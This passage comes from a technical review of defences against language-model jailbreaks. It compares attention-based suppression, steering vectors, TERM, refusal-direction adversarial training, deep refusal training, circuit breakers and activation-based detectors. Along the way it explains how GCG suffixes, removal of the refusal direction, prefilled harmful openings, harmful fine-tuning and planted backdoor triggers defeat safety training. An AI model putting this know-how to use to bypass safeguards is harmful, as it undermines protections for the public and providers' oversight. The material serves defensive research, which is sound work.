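They describe the reduction as up to tenfold, which is more than these figures support. The reduction on Gemma2, about 84%, matches the largest effect of weakening attention sinks in *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*. General performance fell only slightly, by 0.6 to 1.0 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 0.9 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to open-ended requests.

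A defender may still find the remaining success rates too high. On Llama 3.1, nearly one attack in four succeeds. If suffixes succeeded independently, trying three on the same request would give an attacker a 56% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, since some requests are harder than others for every suffix, but testing one attempt per request understates how often an attacker who tries several suffixes can succeed.

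These results also come from a static test. They are good evidence that hijacking suppression weakens triggers already in circulation, but they don't cover adaptive attacks.

### Which parts of attention to change

Hijacking suppression applies one fixed rule to all heads. AttentionSwitch, the defence that Obidov and colleagues propose, instead learns which heads to change and how much. It multiplies the whole output $o$ of a chosen head by a positive number $\alpha$:

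$$\hat{o} = \alpha\, o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left[\lambda\, g\!\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{q}$ is the head's query, the vector that determines what the head attends to, scaled to a standard size, and $d$ is its number of entries. Training sets $w$ and $b$ for each head, $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the change. The defence can therefore strengthen or weaken a head's output depending on the prompt, without changing the output's direction. It works best when it scales 20 to 30% of the heads. It has around 10,000 learned numbers, compared with billions in the model.

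Obidov and colleagues trained the defense on 120 prompts, including some with GCG suffixes, and tested it on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of which were not in the training data. Four models rejected 43% to 87% of the test prompts without the defense and 97% to 100% with it. The share of ordinary requests they answered fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, and the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests they refused rose by 3.6 to 6.4 points.

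Obidov and colleagues also compared AttentionSwitch with ASGuard, a defence that relies more on explanation. ASGuard first diagnoses which heads jailbreaks exploit, then learns how to rescale them. With the same 120 prompts, it raised the rejection rate on a DeepSeek model from 61.7% to only 62.7%. On another model, OpenChat, it reached 97.6%, but the share of ordinary requests answered fell from 99.4% to 70.8%. So it helped to know that attention heads were a good place to intervene, but letting training find the right heads worked better than diagnosing them first. The researchers were testing a rival's method, so ASGuard might do better with more data or more careful tuning.

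AttentionSwitch was also tested against adaptive attacks using GCG and PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. It rejected 85.23% of them on average, while two other defences rejected 79.45% and 65.70%. About one attack in seven therefore succeeded, compared with about one in a hundred in the static test. The two tests used different mixes of attacks, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much adapting helps the attacker.

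A defender can also strengthen the tokens that carry safety instructions instead of weakening the attacker's. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested this on Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, against images altered to draw attention away from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The researchers added 2.0 to the raw attention score of every system-prompt token before the scores were converted into weights that sum to 1. This multiplies the relative weight of those tokens by about 7.4, so a system prompt that received 10% of a head's attention would receive about 45%. ASR on the same images fell from 88.0% to 26.0%. This is good evidence that the loss of attention made the attack work, though nobody has shown that the same correction stops text triggers.

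Attackers can influence all of these defences to some degree, because attention scores and queries depend on the text that the attacker writes. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) avoids this by basing suppression on where a token comes from. Software outside the model labels each token with its origin, and no choice of words can change the label. The defence withstood 2,000 steps of GCG search run directly against it. But it requires fine-tuning, and it is designed to stop prompt injection, where hostile instructions arrive in a document or web page that the model reads. In a jailbreak, the request and the suffix arrive in the same message from the same user, so origin can't separate them. A fixed label also doesn't prevent an attacker from searching for text that still works after suppression weakens it.

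### Steering the model back towards refusal

Steering tries to undo the suffix's effect without blocking the mechanism that produces it. The defender measures how jailbreaks shift the model's activations, then shifts them back by the same amount.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball and colleagues tested whether one such correction works against many kinds of attack. They started with 26 kinds of jailbreak, including role-play, unusual answer formats and GCG suffixes. For each kind that worked well, they took 282 harmful requests, each with and without the jailbreak, and compared the residual-stream vectors at the instruction's last token. With $\Delta a_j^{\ell}$ for the difference at layer $\ell$ and $D$ for the set of pairs, the jailbreak vector for kind $j$ is

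$$v_j^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \Delta a_j^{\ell}$$

While the model ran, they subtracted this vector from every token's residual stream at one middle layer.

In the earlier example of suffix push, the refusal direction was (1, 0), and a suffix moved the model's vector from (5, 2) to (1, 5). The jailbreak vector is the difference, (−4, 3), and subtracting it returns the vector to (5, 2). But subtracting it from a harmless prompt's vector at (0, 2) would give (4, −1), raising the refusal component by 4 as well. Steering by a fixed amount shifts every prompt's vector equally, so whether the model still answers a harmless prompt depends on how far its vector was from refusal before steering.

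Ball and colleagues tested the vectors on jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate before steering was 100%. They tested each vector on the type of jailbreak it came from and on the other types. As controls, they subtracted either a random vector of the same length or the jailbreak vector with its harmfulness direction removed.

| ASR (%) after subtracting | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
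|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The first four rows are based on 240 to 280 attacks each, but the Llama rows are based on only 37 to 50, because few jailbreaks worked on those models. The middle figures for Llama 3 and Llama 3.2 are identical, including their standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.

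The vector from GCG suffixes is the most interesting one for universal triggers. It stopped all 760 attacks on the three models where Ball and colleagues tested it, although most of those attacks were readable text and GCG suffixes are gibberish. The vectors from different kinds of jailbreak also pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Both results support the idea that very different attacks affect the model in much the same way. However, the GCG suffixes were specific to each request. The researchers built a vector from a universal suffix only for MPT, where it left an ASR of 1.8%.

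The random vectors stopped between 15% and 43% of the attacks, sometimes by making the model's answers stray from the question. Much of the effect of a defence that halves attack success may therefore come from disrupting the model, and researchers can't measure how much without a random-vector control.

Removing the harmfulness direction made the vectors much weaker on six of the seven models. This suggests that much of the vectors' effect comes from restoring the model's representation of a request as harmful. Removing the direction made almost no difference on MPT, where the vector must work mainly through another mechanism, which the study did not identify.

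Steering also did more damage than hijacking suppression did. Accuracy on MMLU fell by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna models and MPT, up to 5 on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen. Qwen was also the model on which steering stopped nearly every attack, which suggests that the correction was too strong for it. Ball and colleagues used one layer and one strength throughout and expect better tuning to reduce the loss in accuracy.

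The study's main tests were static. *CounterSteer* (2026) gives some evidence of how well steering resists an attacker who knows about it, though it studies prompt injection against AI agents. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, steering cut ASR from 47.5% to 7.9% and kept 94.4% of the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. GCG attacks that used the exact steering vector and aimed to alter the details of the agent's actions succeeded in at most one of 52 cases per run. However, one of the two searches never came close to its target, so its failure may reflect a weak search more than a strong defence. Attackers who tried up to 24 variants against the running agent succeeded in 3 of 18 cases.

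### Reversing a layer's update

Steering needs a direction, and a direction taken from known jailbreaks may not suit new ones. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, used a different signal, the spread of the model's attention. If a head gives weights $p_1, \dots, p_K$ to $K$ tokens, its normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

This is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets the same amount. For four tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.68.

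TERM averages this number over the heads of one layer at the end of the prompt and keeps the result as a baseline. As the model writes, TERM compares its current attention with the baseline. If attention has become more spread out by more than a small margin, a signal $\eta_t$ rises from near 0 towards 1. TERM smooths the signal over time and uses it to rescale what the layer adds to the residual stream of the most recent tokens:

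$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t \qquad\qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t)$$

$\omega_t$ multiplies the layer's update, so a value of 1 leaves the update unchanged and 0 removes it. In the settings used for Llama 3.1, $\beta$ is 9 and $\rho$ is 0.5. A single strong signal then raises $C$ from 0 to 0.5, and $1 - \beta C$ falls to −3.5, which the limit raises to −1. The layer then subtracts what it would normally have added, so TERM behaves more like a switch than a gradual control.

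Nearly all of TERM's protection comes from reversing the update. When Dang and colleagues allowed TERM to reduce the update to zero but not to reverse it, the share of attacks blocked on Llama 3.1 fell from 97.0% to 41.7%, close to the 38.1% of the undefended model. Hijacking suppression, by contrast, only needs to weaken a contribution. Dang and colleagues found that the reversal moved the vectors of GCG prompts towards the refusal direction and those of harmless prompts away from it, but nobody has explained why reversing one layer's update should restore refusal.

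One possible link to hijacking is that a suffix concentrates attention near the end of the prompt, which makes later attention look spread out by comparison. The evidence for this is poor, because the results were identical whether the baseline covered the last 2 tokens or the last 256.

Dang and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack and compared TERM with seven other defences. The strongest of the other defences was AdaSteer, which steers the model along directions for refusal and harmfulness and adjusts the strength of the steering to each prompt.

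| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All attacks blocked (%)** | | | |
| No defence | 38.1 | 41.4 | 30.3 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 | 91.7 | 85.9 |
| TERM | 97.0 | 98.4 | 89.3 |
| **GCG attacks blocked (%)** | | | |
| No defence | 60 | 88 | 90 |
| AdaSteer | 90 | 92 | 86 |
| TERM | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| **Harmless requests refused (%)** | | | |
| No defence | 5.6 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
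| AdaSteer | 2.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| TERM | 1.4 | 0.6 | 6.8 |

TERM blocked more attacks than AdaSteer on all three models and refused fewer harmless requests, without using a refusal direction. This is some evidence against the view that a defence needs an explanation of refusal, though AdaSteer was only 3 to 7 points behind. The GCG results are weaker evidence, because two of the undefended models already blocked about nine in ten of these attacks. All the GCG percentages are even numbers, which suggests a set of 50 prompts. If so, TERM's gain on Gemma 2 is one prompt.

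The benefits were less consistent on other models. On Qwen3-8B, the share of attacks blocked rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%. On Qwen3-14B it rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 2.9% to 7.4%, and GCG attacks succeeded slightly more often against the defended model. Dang and colleagues also found that, of 650 attack prompts, Qwen3-14B with TERM blocked about 103 that had previously succeeded but let through about 56 that it had previously blocked. All five Qwen3 models in this comparison showed changes in both directions. The average block rate doesn't show these newly successful attacks, and an attacker who can try several prompts benefits from them even if the average improves.

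With TERM, a model produces 94.3% as much output per second as it does undefended. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.7 points, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell by 2.7 points on Llama 3.1 and 3.8 on Qwen2.5. The choice of layer matters a great deal, since reversing the last layer of Llama 3.1 made the model refuse over 96% of the harmless requests in one test set. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

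### What the defender needs

| Method | Needed in advance | Largest loss on MMLU | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking suppression | Positions of the template tokens, two settings | 1.0 points | Static |
| AttentionSwitch | 30 to 120 example prompts, a short training run | 1.6 points | Static and adaptive |
| Jailbreak vector | 282 pairs of prompts from an attack that works | 16 points | Static |
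| TERM | Harmful and harmless prompts to choose the layer | 0.7 points | Static |

Hijacking suppression is the only one of the four methods that needs no examples of attacks or harmful requests to set up, beyond whatever the defender uses to choose its two settings. It uses knowledge of the mechanism instead, which is the advantage claimed for defending at the mechanism. The other methods rely less on that knowledge and more on data. Their success rates look better, but they are hard to compare because the studies used different attacks and models. The suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues used worked 60% of the time before the defence, while most of the GCG attacks on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 in the TERM study failed without any defence.

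All four methods require control over the model's computation, so a company that only buys access to a model through an interface cannot add them. They suit a provider that runs the model, including one that serves a model with public weights. An attacker can build a suffix on a downloaded copy of such a model, but has to send it to the provider's version, where the defence is running. Someone who runs the downloaded copy privately can leave the defence out, so a developer who wants to protect copies that other people run has to put the defence into the weights.

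## Training the model so that the mechanism no longer leads to compliance

A developer can build the defence into the weights by changing the model's internal vectors during training in the way a successful suffix would, and training the model to refuse anyway. Afterwards, a suffix may still dominate the template tokens and push the vector away from refusal, but if the training has worked, this no longer leads to compliance.

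The protection does not hold against someone who retrains their own copy of the model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Someone who can do that doesn't need a trigger, so the defence is for models that an honest operator serves to the public.

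### Removing the refusal direction during training

The best-known method of this kind is based on the assumption that attacks work by removing the refusal direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared the model's vectors for harmful requests before and after four kinds of successful attack, including GCG suffixes and hand-written jailbreaks. On three models, the average shift pointed away from refusal in all but the earliest layers. They then reset the refusal component of attacked prompts to its average value on harmful requests with no attack added, which stopped nearly all the attacks without making the replies worse.

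Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so the reset might stop an attack that worked in some other way. The argument therefore needs both the finding that attacks lower the component along this direction and the finding that restoring it is enough to undo them.

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the most damaging change to a prompt or to the model's vectors, then trains the model to withstand it. With $H_x$ for the model's vectors on request $x$, $\delta$ for a change to them, $y_r$ for a refusal and $y_c$ for a compliant answer, the aim is

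$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid H_x + \delta)}{p_\theta(y_c \mid H_x + \delta)}\right]$$

Finding the inner minimum takes the most computation, because it requires a new search for every training example. Yu and colleagues skip the search and remove the refusal direction instead. To check that this comes close to the worst case, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and refusal directions from the last few layers did nearly the most damage. This test is lenient because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to anything the model uses. The result shows that the refusal direction matters, but it doesn't rule out something more damaging.

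Their method, ReFAT, repeats the following steps:

1. Every four training steps, recompute the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, since the model's vectors change as it learns.
2. For each harmful request, remove the direction at every layer with probability $q$, and otherwise leave the vectors alone.
3. Train the model to refuse in both cases.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests helpfully, with nothing removed.

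Writing $R$ for the refusal component at all layers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid H_x - R)\big] - (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid H_x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid H_x)\big]$$

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a harmful request gives the vector (5, 2). Removing the refusal direction leaves (0, 2), so the model has to learn to refuse using only the information in the second number. That number probably contains useful information about the request, given the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

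Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with four other kinds of training. Plain refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but removes nothing from the model's vectors. R2D2 is ordinary adversarial training on suffixes that GCG keeps finding as the model learns. The other two use gradients to find harmful changes to the model's vectors. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes the vectors that represent the input tokens, and latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the residual stream. The last column of the table gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step (backward passes compute gradients).

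| ASR (%) | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, direction removed | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, direction removed | Gemma 7B, GCG | Gemma 7B, direction removed | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1 | 53.3 | 63.5 | 85.6 | 61.4 | 92.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 44.2 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | – | – | 2,566 / 6 |
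| CAT | 11.8 | 36.5 | 19.9 | 67.2 | 14.9 | 64.4 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 45.0 | – | – | – | – | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 18.8 | 1.5 / 1 |

More refusal training barely helps against suffixes. Against GCG suffixes, ReFAT is about as good as CAT and LAT. They differ by two to four points on 400 requests, which could be noise. ReFAT is the only method that does well when the attacker removes the refusal direction, which is the attack it trains the model to resist, but that attack requires control of the model's computation.

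Using the explanation clearly reduced the compute needed for training. Yu and colleagues report a 1,700-fold saving over R2D2, but this counts only forward passes. Counting both forward and backward passes, R2D2 needs about 1,000 times as many as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT need nine times as many. ReFAT reduced utility only slightly, lowering MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points.

ReFAT may also protect against a wider range of attacks. On Mistral, PAIR's rewritten prompts succeeded 21.8% of the time against ReFAT, 39.5% against R2D2 and 45.7% against CAT. Training on found triggers seems to protect a model mostly against triggers of that kind. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested a Mistral model trained with R2D2 and found that GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time.

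These tests are harder than a test with old suffixes, because GCG searched for new ones on the defended model. But the search used GCG's usual objective, without adapting it to the defence. It also optimised each suffix for a single request, so the results provide little evidence about universal suffixes.

Some of the suffixes that still beat ReFAT shifted the reply into another language or into slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction, which they computed from standard English instructions, misses part of what the model uses to refuse in other kinds of text. They suggest computing it from more varied instructions.

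### Training refusal to last beyond the first words

Another weakness of safety training is that it mainly affects the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to each token of a harmful answer before and after safety training. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and little after that. Apparently, a model can score well on safety by learning to open with a refusal. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with an apology.

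The same shortcut leaves the rest of the reply unprotected. If $h$ is a harmful answer to request $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the whole answer unlikely by shrinking the first factor while the second stays near 1. An attacker who gets past the first token then meets little resistance. (This is not the sense in which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking "shallow", which concerns the tokens *before* the reply.)

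The remedy is to train on replies that start badly and then recover. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama 2 to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was 0, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$:

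$$\min_\theta\; 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer pre-written | 42.1 | 2.8 | 93% |
| First 40 tokens pre-written | 57.0 | 4.5 | 92% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 | 79% |
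| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5 | 18.4 | 50% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 | 71% |

The model's score on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training imitates pre-written openings and worked best against them. It worked less well against suffixes, which fits the earlier knockout result that a suffix does more than elicit a bad opening.

A second remedy protects the opening words when a customer fine-tunes the model through a provider's service. Qi and colleagues changed the training loss so that the gradient at token $t$ has the weight

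$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\Big(\beta_t\big[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A token's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times more likely, its weight is about 0.02 if it is the third token of the reply and 0.89 if it is the thirtieth. The opening therefore stays close to the original model's, while the rest of the reply can change.

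After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% without it. When the examples planted a backdoor trigger, the rates were 10.9% and 90.9%. The loss hardly affected what the model learned from two of three harmless datasets, but it lowered accuracy on the third, GSM8K, by 4.3 points.

Researchers still use defences that preserve how a model begins its response. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested one for code-writing models that anchors the initial decision to refuse. Across five models, the probability of opening with a refusal was 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards. With the defence, it was 0.34 to 0.77, a large recovery, though a sizeable part of the damage remained on every model.

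### Rebuilding refusal across layers and along the reply

The most direct successor combines the two ideas. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ at random places while the model learns to refuse after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. At layer $l$ and token $t$, the model's vector becomes

$$h' = h - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,(\hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h)$$

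$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At the recommended setting of $p = 0.5$, the training removes the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token position. Later layers that keep the direction can restore refusal after earlier layers have lost it, so this trains the model to rebuild refusal partway through its computation.

Xie and colleagues varied $p$ on Llama 3 and kept the data the same:

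| Removal probability $p$ | GCG ASR (%) | ASR with direction removed (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

This is good evidence that simulating the mechanism protects the model, since nothing else changed and GCG's success fell steadily. But the model also refuses more harmless requests. Researchers designed the harmless requests in the test sets to look harmful, so the increase in refusals should be smaller for everyday requests.

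Another of their experiments counts against the theory that suffixes work only by removing the refusal direction. When Xie and colleagues kept the random removal in training but left out the harmful openings, removing the direction never made the trained model comply, yet GCG suffixes still succeeded half the time. GCG also succeeded 50% of the time after training with harmful openings alone, and only the combination reduced this to 2%. A suffix may therefore succeed either by weakening refusal or by getting the model past its opening words, so a defense that blocks only one of these would still be vulnerable to the other.

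DeepRefusal cut GCG's success rate from 24–82% to 0–8% across four models. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original, but Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. On Mistral, an attack that disguises requests as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

The training also left Llama 2 partly open to attack. Removing the original model's refusal direction from the trained model never made it comply, but removing a direction recomputed on the trained model did so 36.9% of the time. The training seems to have moved part of refusal onto a new direction instead of spreading it out. An attacker who optimises against the trained model could target that new direction.

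ReFAT recomputes the direction during training, which should prevent this. But when Xie and colleagues recomputed it in their own method, removal still succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 10.4% in the ReFAT study. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. It is hard to tell which study is right because their baselines differ so much. Removing the direction from the original Llama 3 succeeded 53.3% of the time in one study and 92.5% in the other. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation can make it impossible to compare defences fairly.

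Later work has looked for other ways to make refusal last. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages. At positions 20 to 100 of the reply, these models suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with standard preference optimisation. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models already hold much of the knowledge they need. Inserting template tokens in the middle of a reply exposed an internal signal of harmfulness that was much clearer than at the reply's own words. If so, training mainly has to connect this existing signal to refusal.

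*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the refusal direction directly into the weights. This cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4% on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for medicine.

Recent open models show little sign of such training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) removed one direction from each of its test models, and their refusal rates fell from between 92% and 99% to between 2% and 6%. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and two other recent models with their predecessors and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder. Either the developers have not trained their models to resist removal of the direction, or that training has not worked.

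### Circuit breakers

A developer can try to make the harmful state useless instead of teaching the model to refuse from a damaged state. In 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues did this with a method they called circuit breakers, which trains a model so that its internal vectors for harmful answers are at right angles to their original direction, while its vectors for ordinary text stay where they were. GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral, with almost no loss on standard measures of ability.

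The side effects were larger than those measures suggested. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* found that refusals of harmless prompts on one test set rose from 4% to 38.5%. (Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.44% to 42.84%. Their MMLU and GSM8K figures for Llama 3 with circuit breakers match those for Mistral to two decimal places, so this is probably a copying error.)

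*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) then reported an ASR of 100% on both models, using an improved version of an attack that had reached 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral in the original study. The attack changes the vectors that represent the input, so a user could not reproduce it by typing text. Zou, Phan and colleagues had already called this an unrealistically strong threat model. The new result refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand worst-case attacks, but it doesn't show that universal triggers work against them. Later researchers have still taken it as a warning, and *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) treats it as part of the standard that any new defence of this type has to meet.

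Xie and colleagues found another gap in circuit-breaker training. Removing the refusal direction from the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 worked only 1.2% of the time when the direction was computed on that version, but 48.0% of the time when it was computed on the original Llama 3. The training had made the direction harder to find, but removing it could still stop the model from refusing.

### What exact knowledge is worth

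A planted trigger can show how much a defender would gain from knowing exactly how an attack works. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model open with a refusal and then comply anyway. Standard realignment, which retrains the model on clean examples, hardly affected this behavior. They then gave the defender the exact wording of the opening refusal and trained the model to continue refusing after it. In the last test, the defender also knew the trigger.

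| Training after the trigger was in place | ASR with trigger (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 47.5 |
| Standard realignment, 3 passes over the data | 98.1 | 42.3 |
| Standard realignment, 5 passes | 85.6 | 41.8 |
| Standard realignment, 7 passes | 4.3 | 38.1 |
| Opening refusal known | 4.3 | 42.9 |
| Opening refusal and trigger known | 0.0 | 42.2 |

The informed defence lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 42.9%. Three passes of standard realignment lowered it just as much but did almost nothing to stop the trigger. Seven passes matched the informed defence's ASR but lowered the score by nearly five points more. Knowledge of the mechanism therefore helped preserve utility as well as stop the trigger. The informed defence still seriously harmed the model's ability to follow instructions, lowering its score on a strict test from 74.9%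 to 60.6%, and to 53.2% when the defender also knew the trigger.

A planted trigger is in most respects easier to remove than an optimised one, although the planter makes it harder by training it to survive later retraining. It has one fixed string and one fixed way of opening the reply, so a defender who learns them can put them in the training data, and the test then uses the same string. With an optimised trigger, the attacker can search for a new suffix on the retrained model. The defender may know which way that suffix will push the model's vectors, but not the suffix itself or the words that will open the reply.

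## Detecting a trigger by its traces in the model's activations

A defender who knows which way a suffix pushes the model's vectors can also use this to detect attacks. A detector checks the vectors while the model processes a prompt, and flags the prompt if they look like those of an attack. Unlike hijacking suppression, which changes the computation for every prompt, a detector doesn't change it. Harmless prompts get the same answers as they would without the detector unless it flags them, so users are worse off only when there is a false alarm. The provider can choose how to respond to a flag, for example by refusing the prompt or having a human check it.

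A suffix doesn't change the signs of harm at the words of the request, but it has to lower the refusal component at the template tokens. A successful attack should therefore combine signs of harm with a low refusal component. Ordinary prompts rarely do this, because harmful ones have signs of harm and a high refusal component, while harmless ones have little of either.

Researchers have found such traces. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 3 8B to tell harmful text from harmless text, without training on any jailbreaks, and tested them on several kinds of jailbreak, including GCG. For the median kind, the better probes caught at least 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found distinct patterns for jailbreak prompts in the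 layers of GPT-J, Llama, Mistral and Mamba2, which is not a transformer. They warn that a layer where jailbreak prompts are easy to tell from others need not be a cause of the jailbreak.

Their models included base models, which have had no safety training. A jailbreak has little refusal to override in these models, so part of the trace must come from something else, perhaps the odd wording of jailbreak prompts. A detector can also work well using that part of the trace, but an attacker may remove it by changing the wording.

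### Two directions and two thresholds

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for both signs at once. It uses two directions, which the paper calls concepts. To find the toxic concept, the researchers pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtract the vectors at the final token, and take the direction that best captures the differences. They find the jailbreak concept the same way, by pairing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones. For each concept, JBShield uses the layer where the two kinds of prompt are least alike.

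A new prompt with vector $a$ then gets two scores, each a cosine similarity computed at the layer for that concept:

$$s_{\text{toxic}} = \cos\left(a - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}},\; v_{\text{toxic}}\right) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{jailbreak}} = \cos\left(a - \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}},\; v_{\text{jailbreak}}\right)$$

The bars mark averages over 30 calibration prompts of each kind. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should reach only the toxic threshold, and the model will normally refuse it without help. A harmless role-play prompt should reach only the jailbreak threshold, and there is no reason to stop it.

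The rule did not work this way on every model. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues replaced the harmful content in 850 jailbreak prompts with harmless content, JBShield correctly let through 91 to 97% of the edited prompts on three models, but only 19% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. On those two models, the jailbreak text around the request was apparently enough to raise the toxic score.

To see what the directions represent, the researchers found the words in the model's vocabulary closest to them. On Mistral, the toxic direction computed from GCG prompts was close to "caution" and "warning", as it was for plain harmful requests. This supports the idea that the model still represents the harm. The jailbreak directions of several attacks were close to "sure" or "yes", but the words closest to GCG's had no evident connection with complying, so the jailbreak concept is harder to interpret for suffixes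 than for readable jailbreaks.

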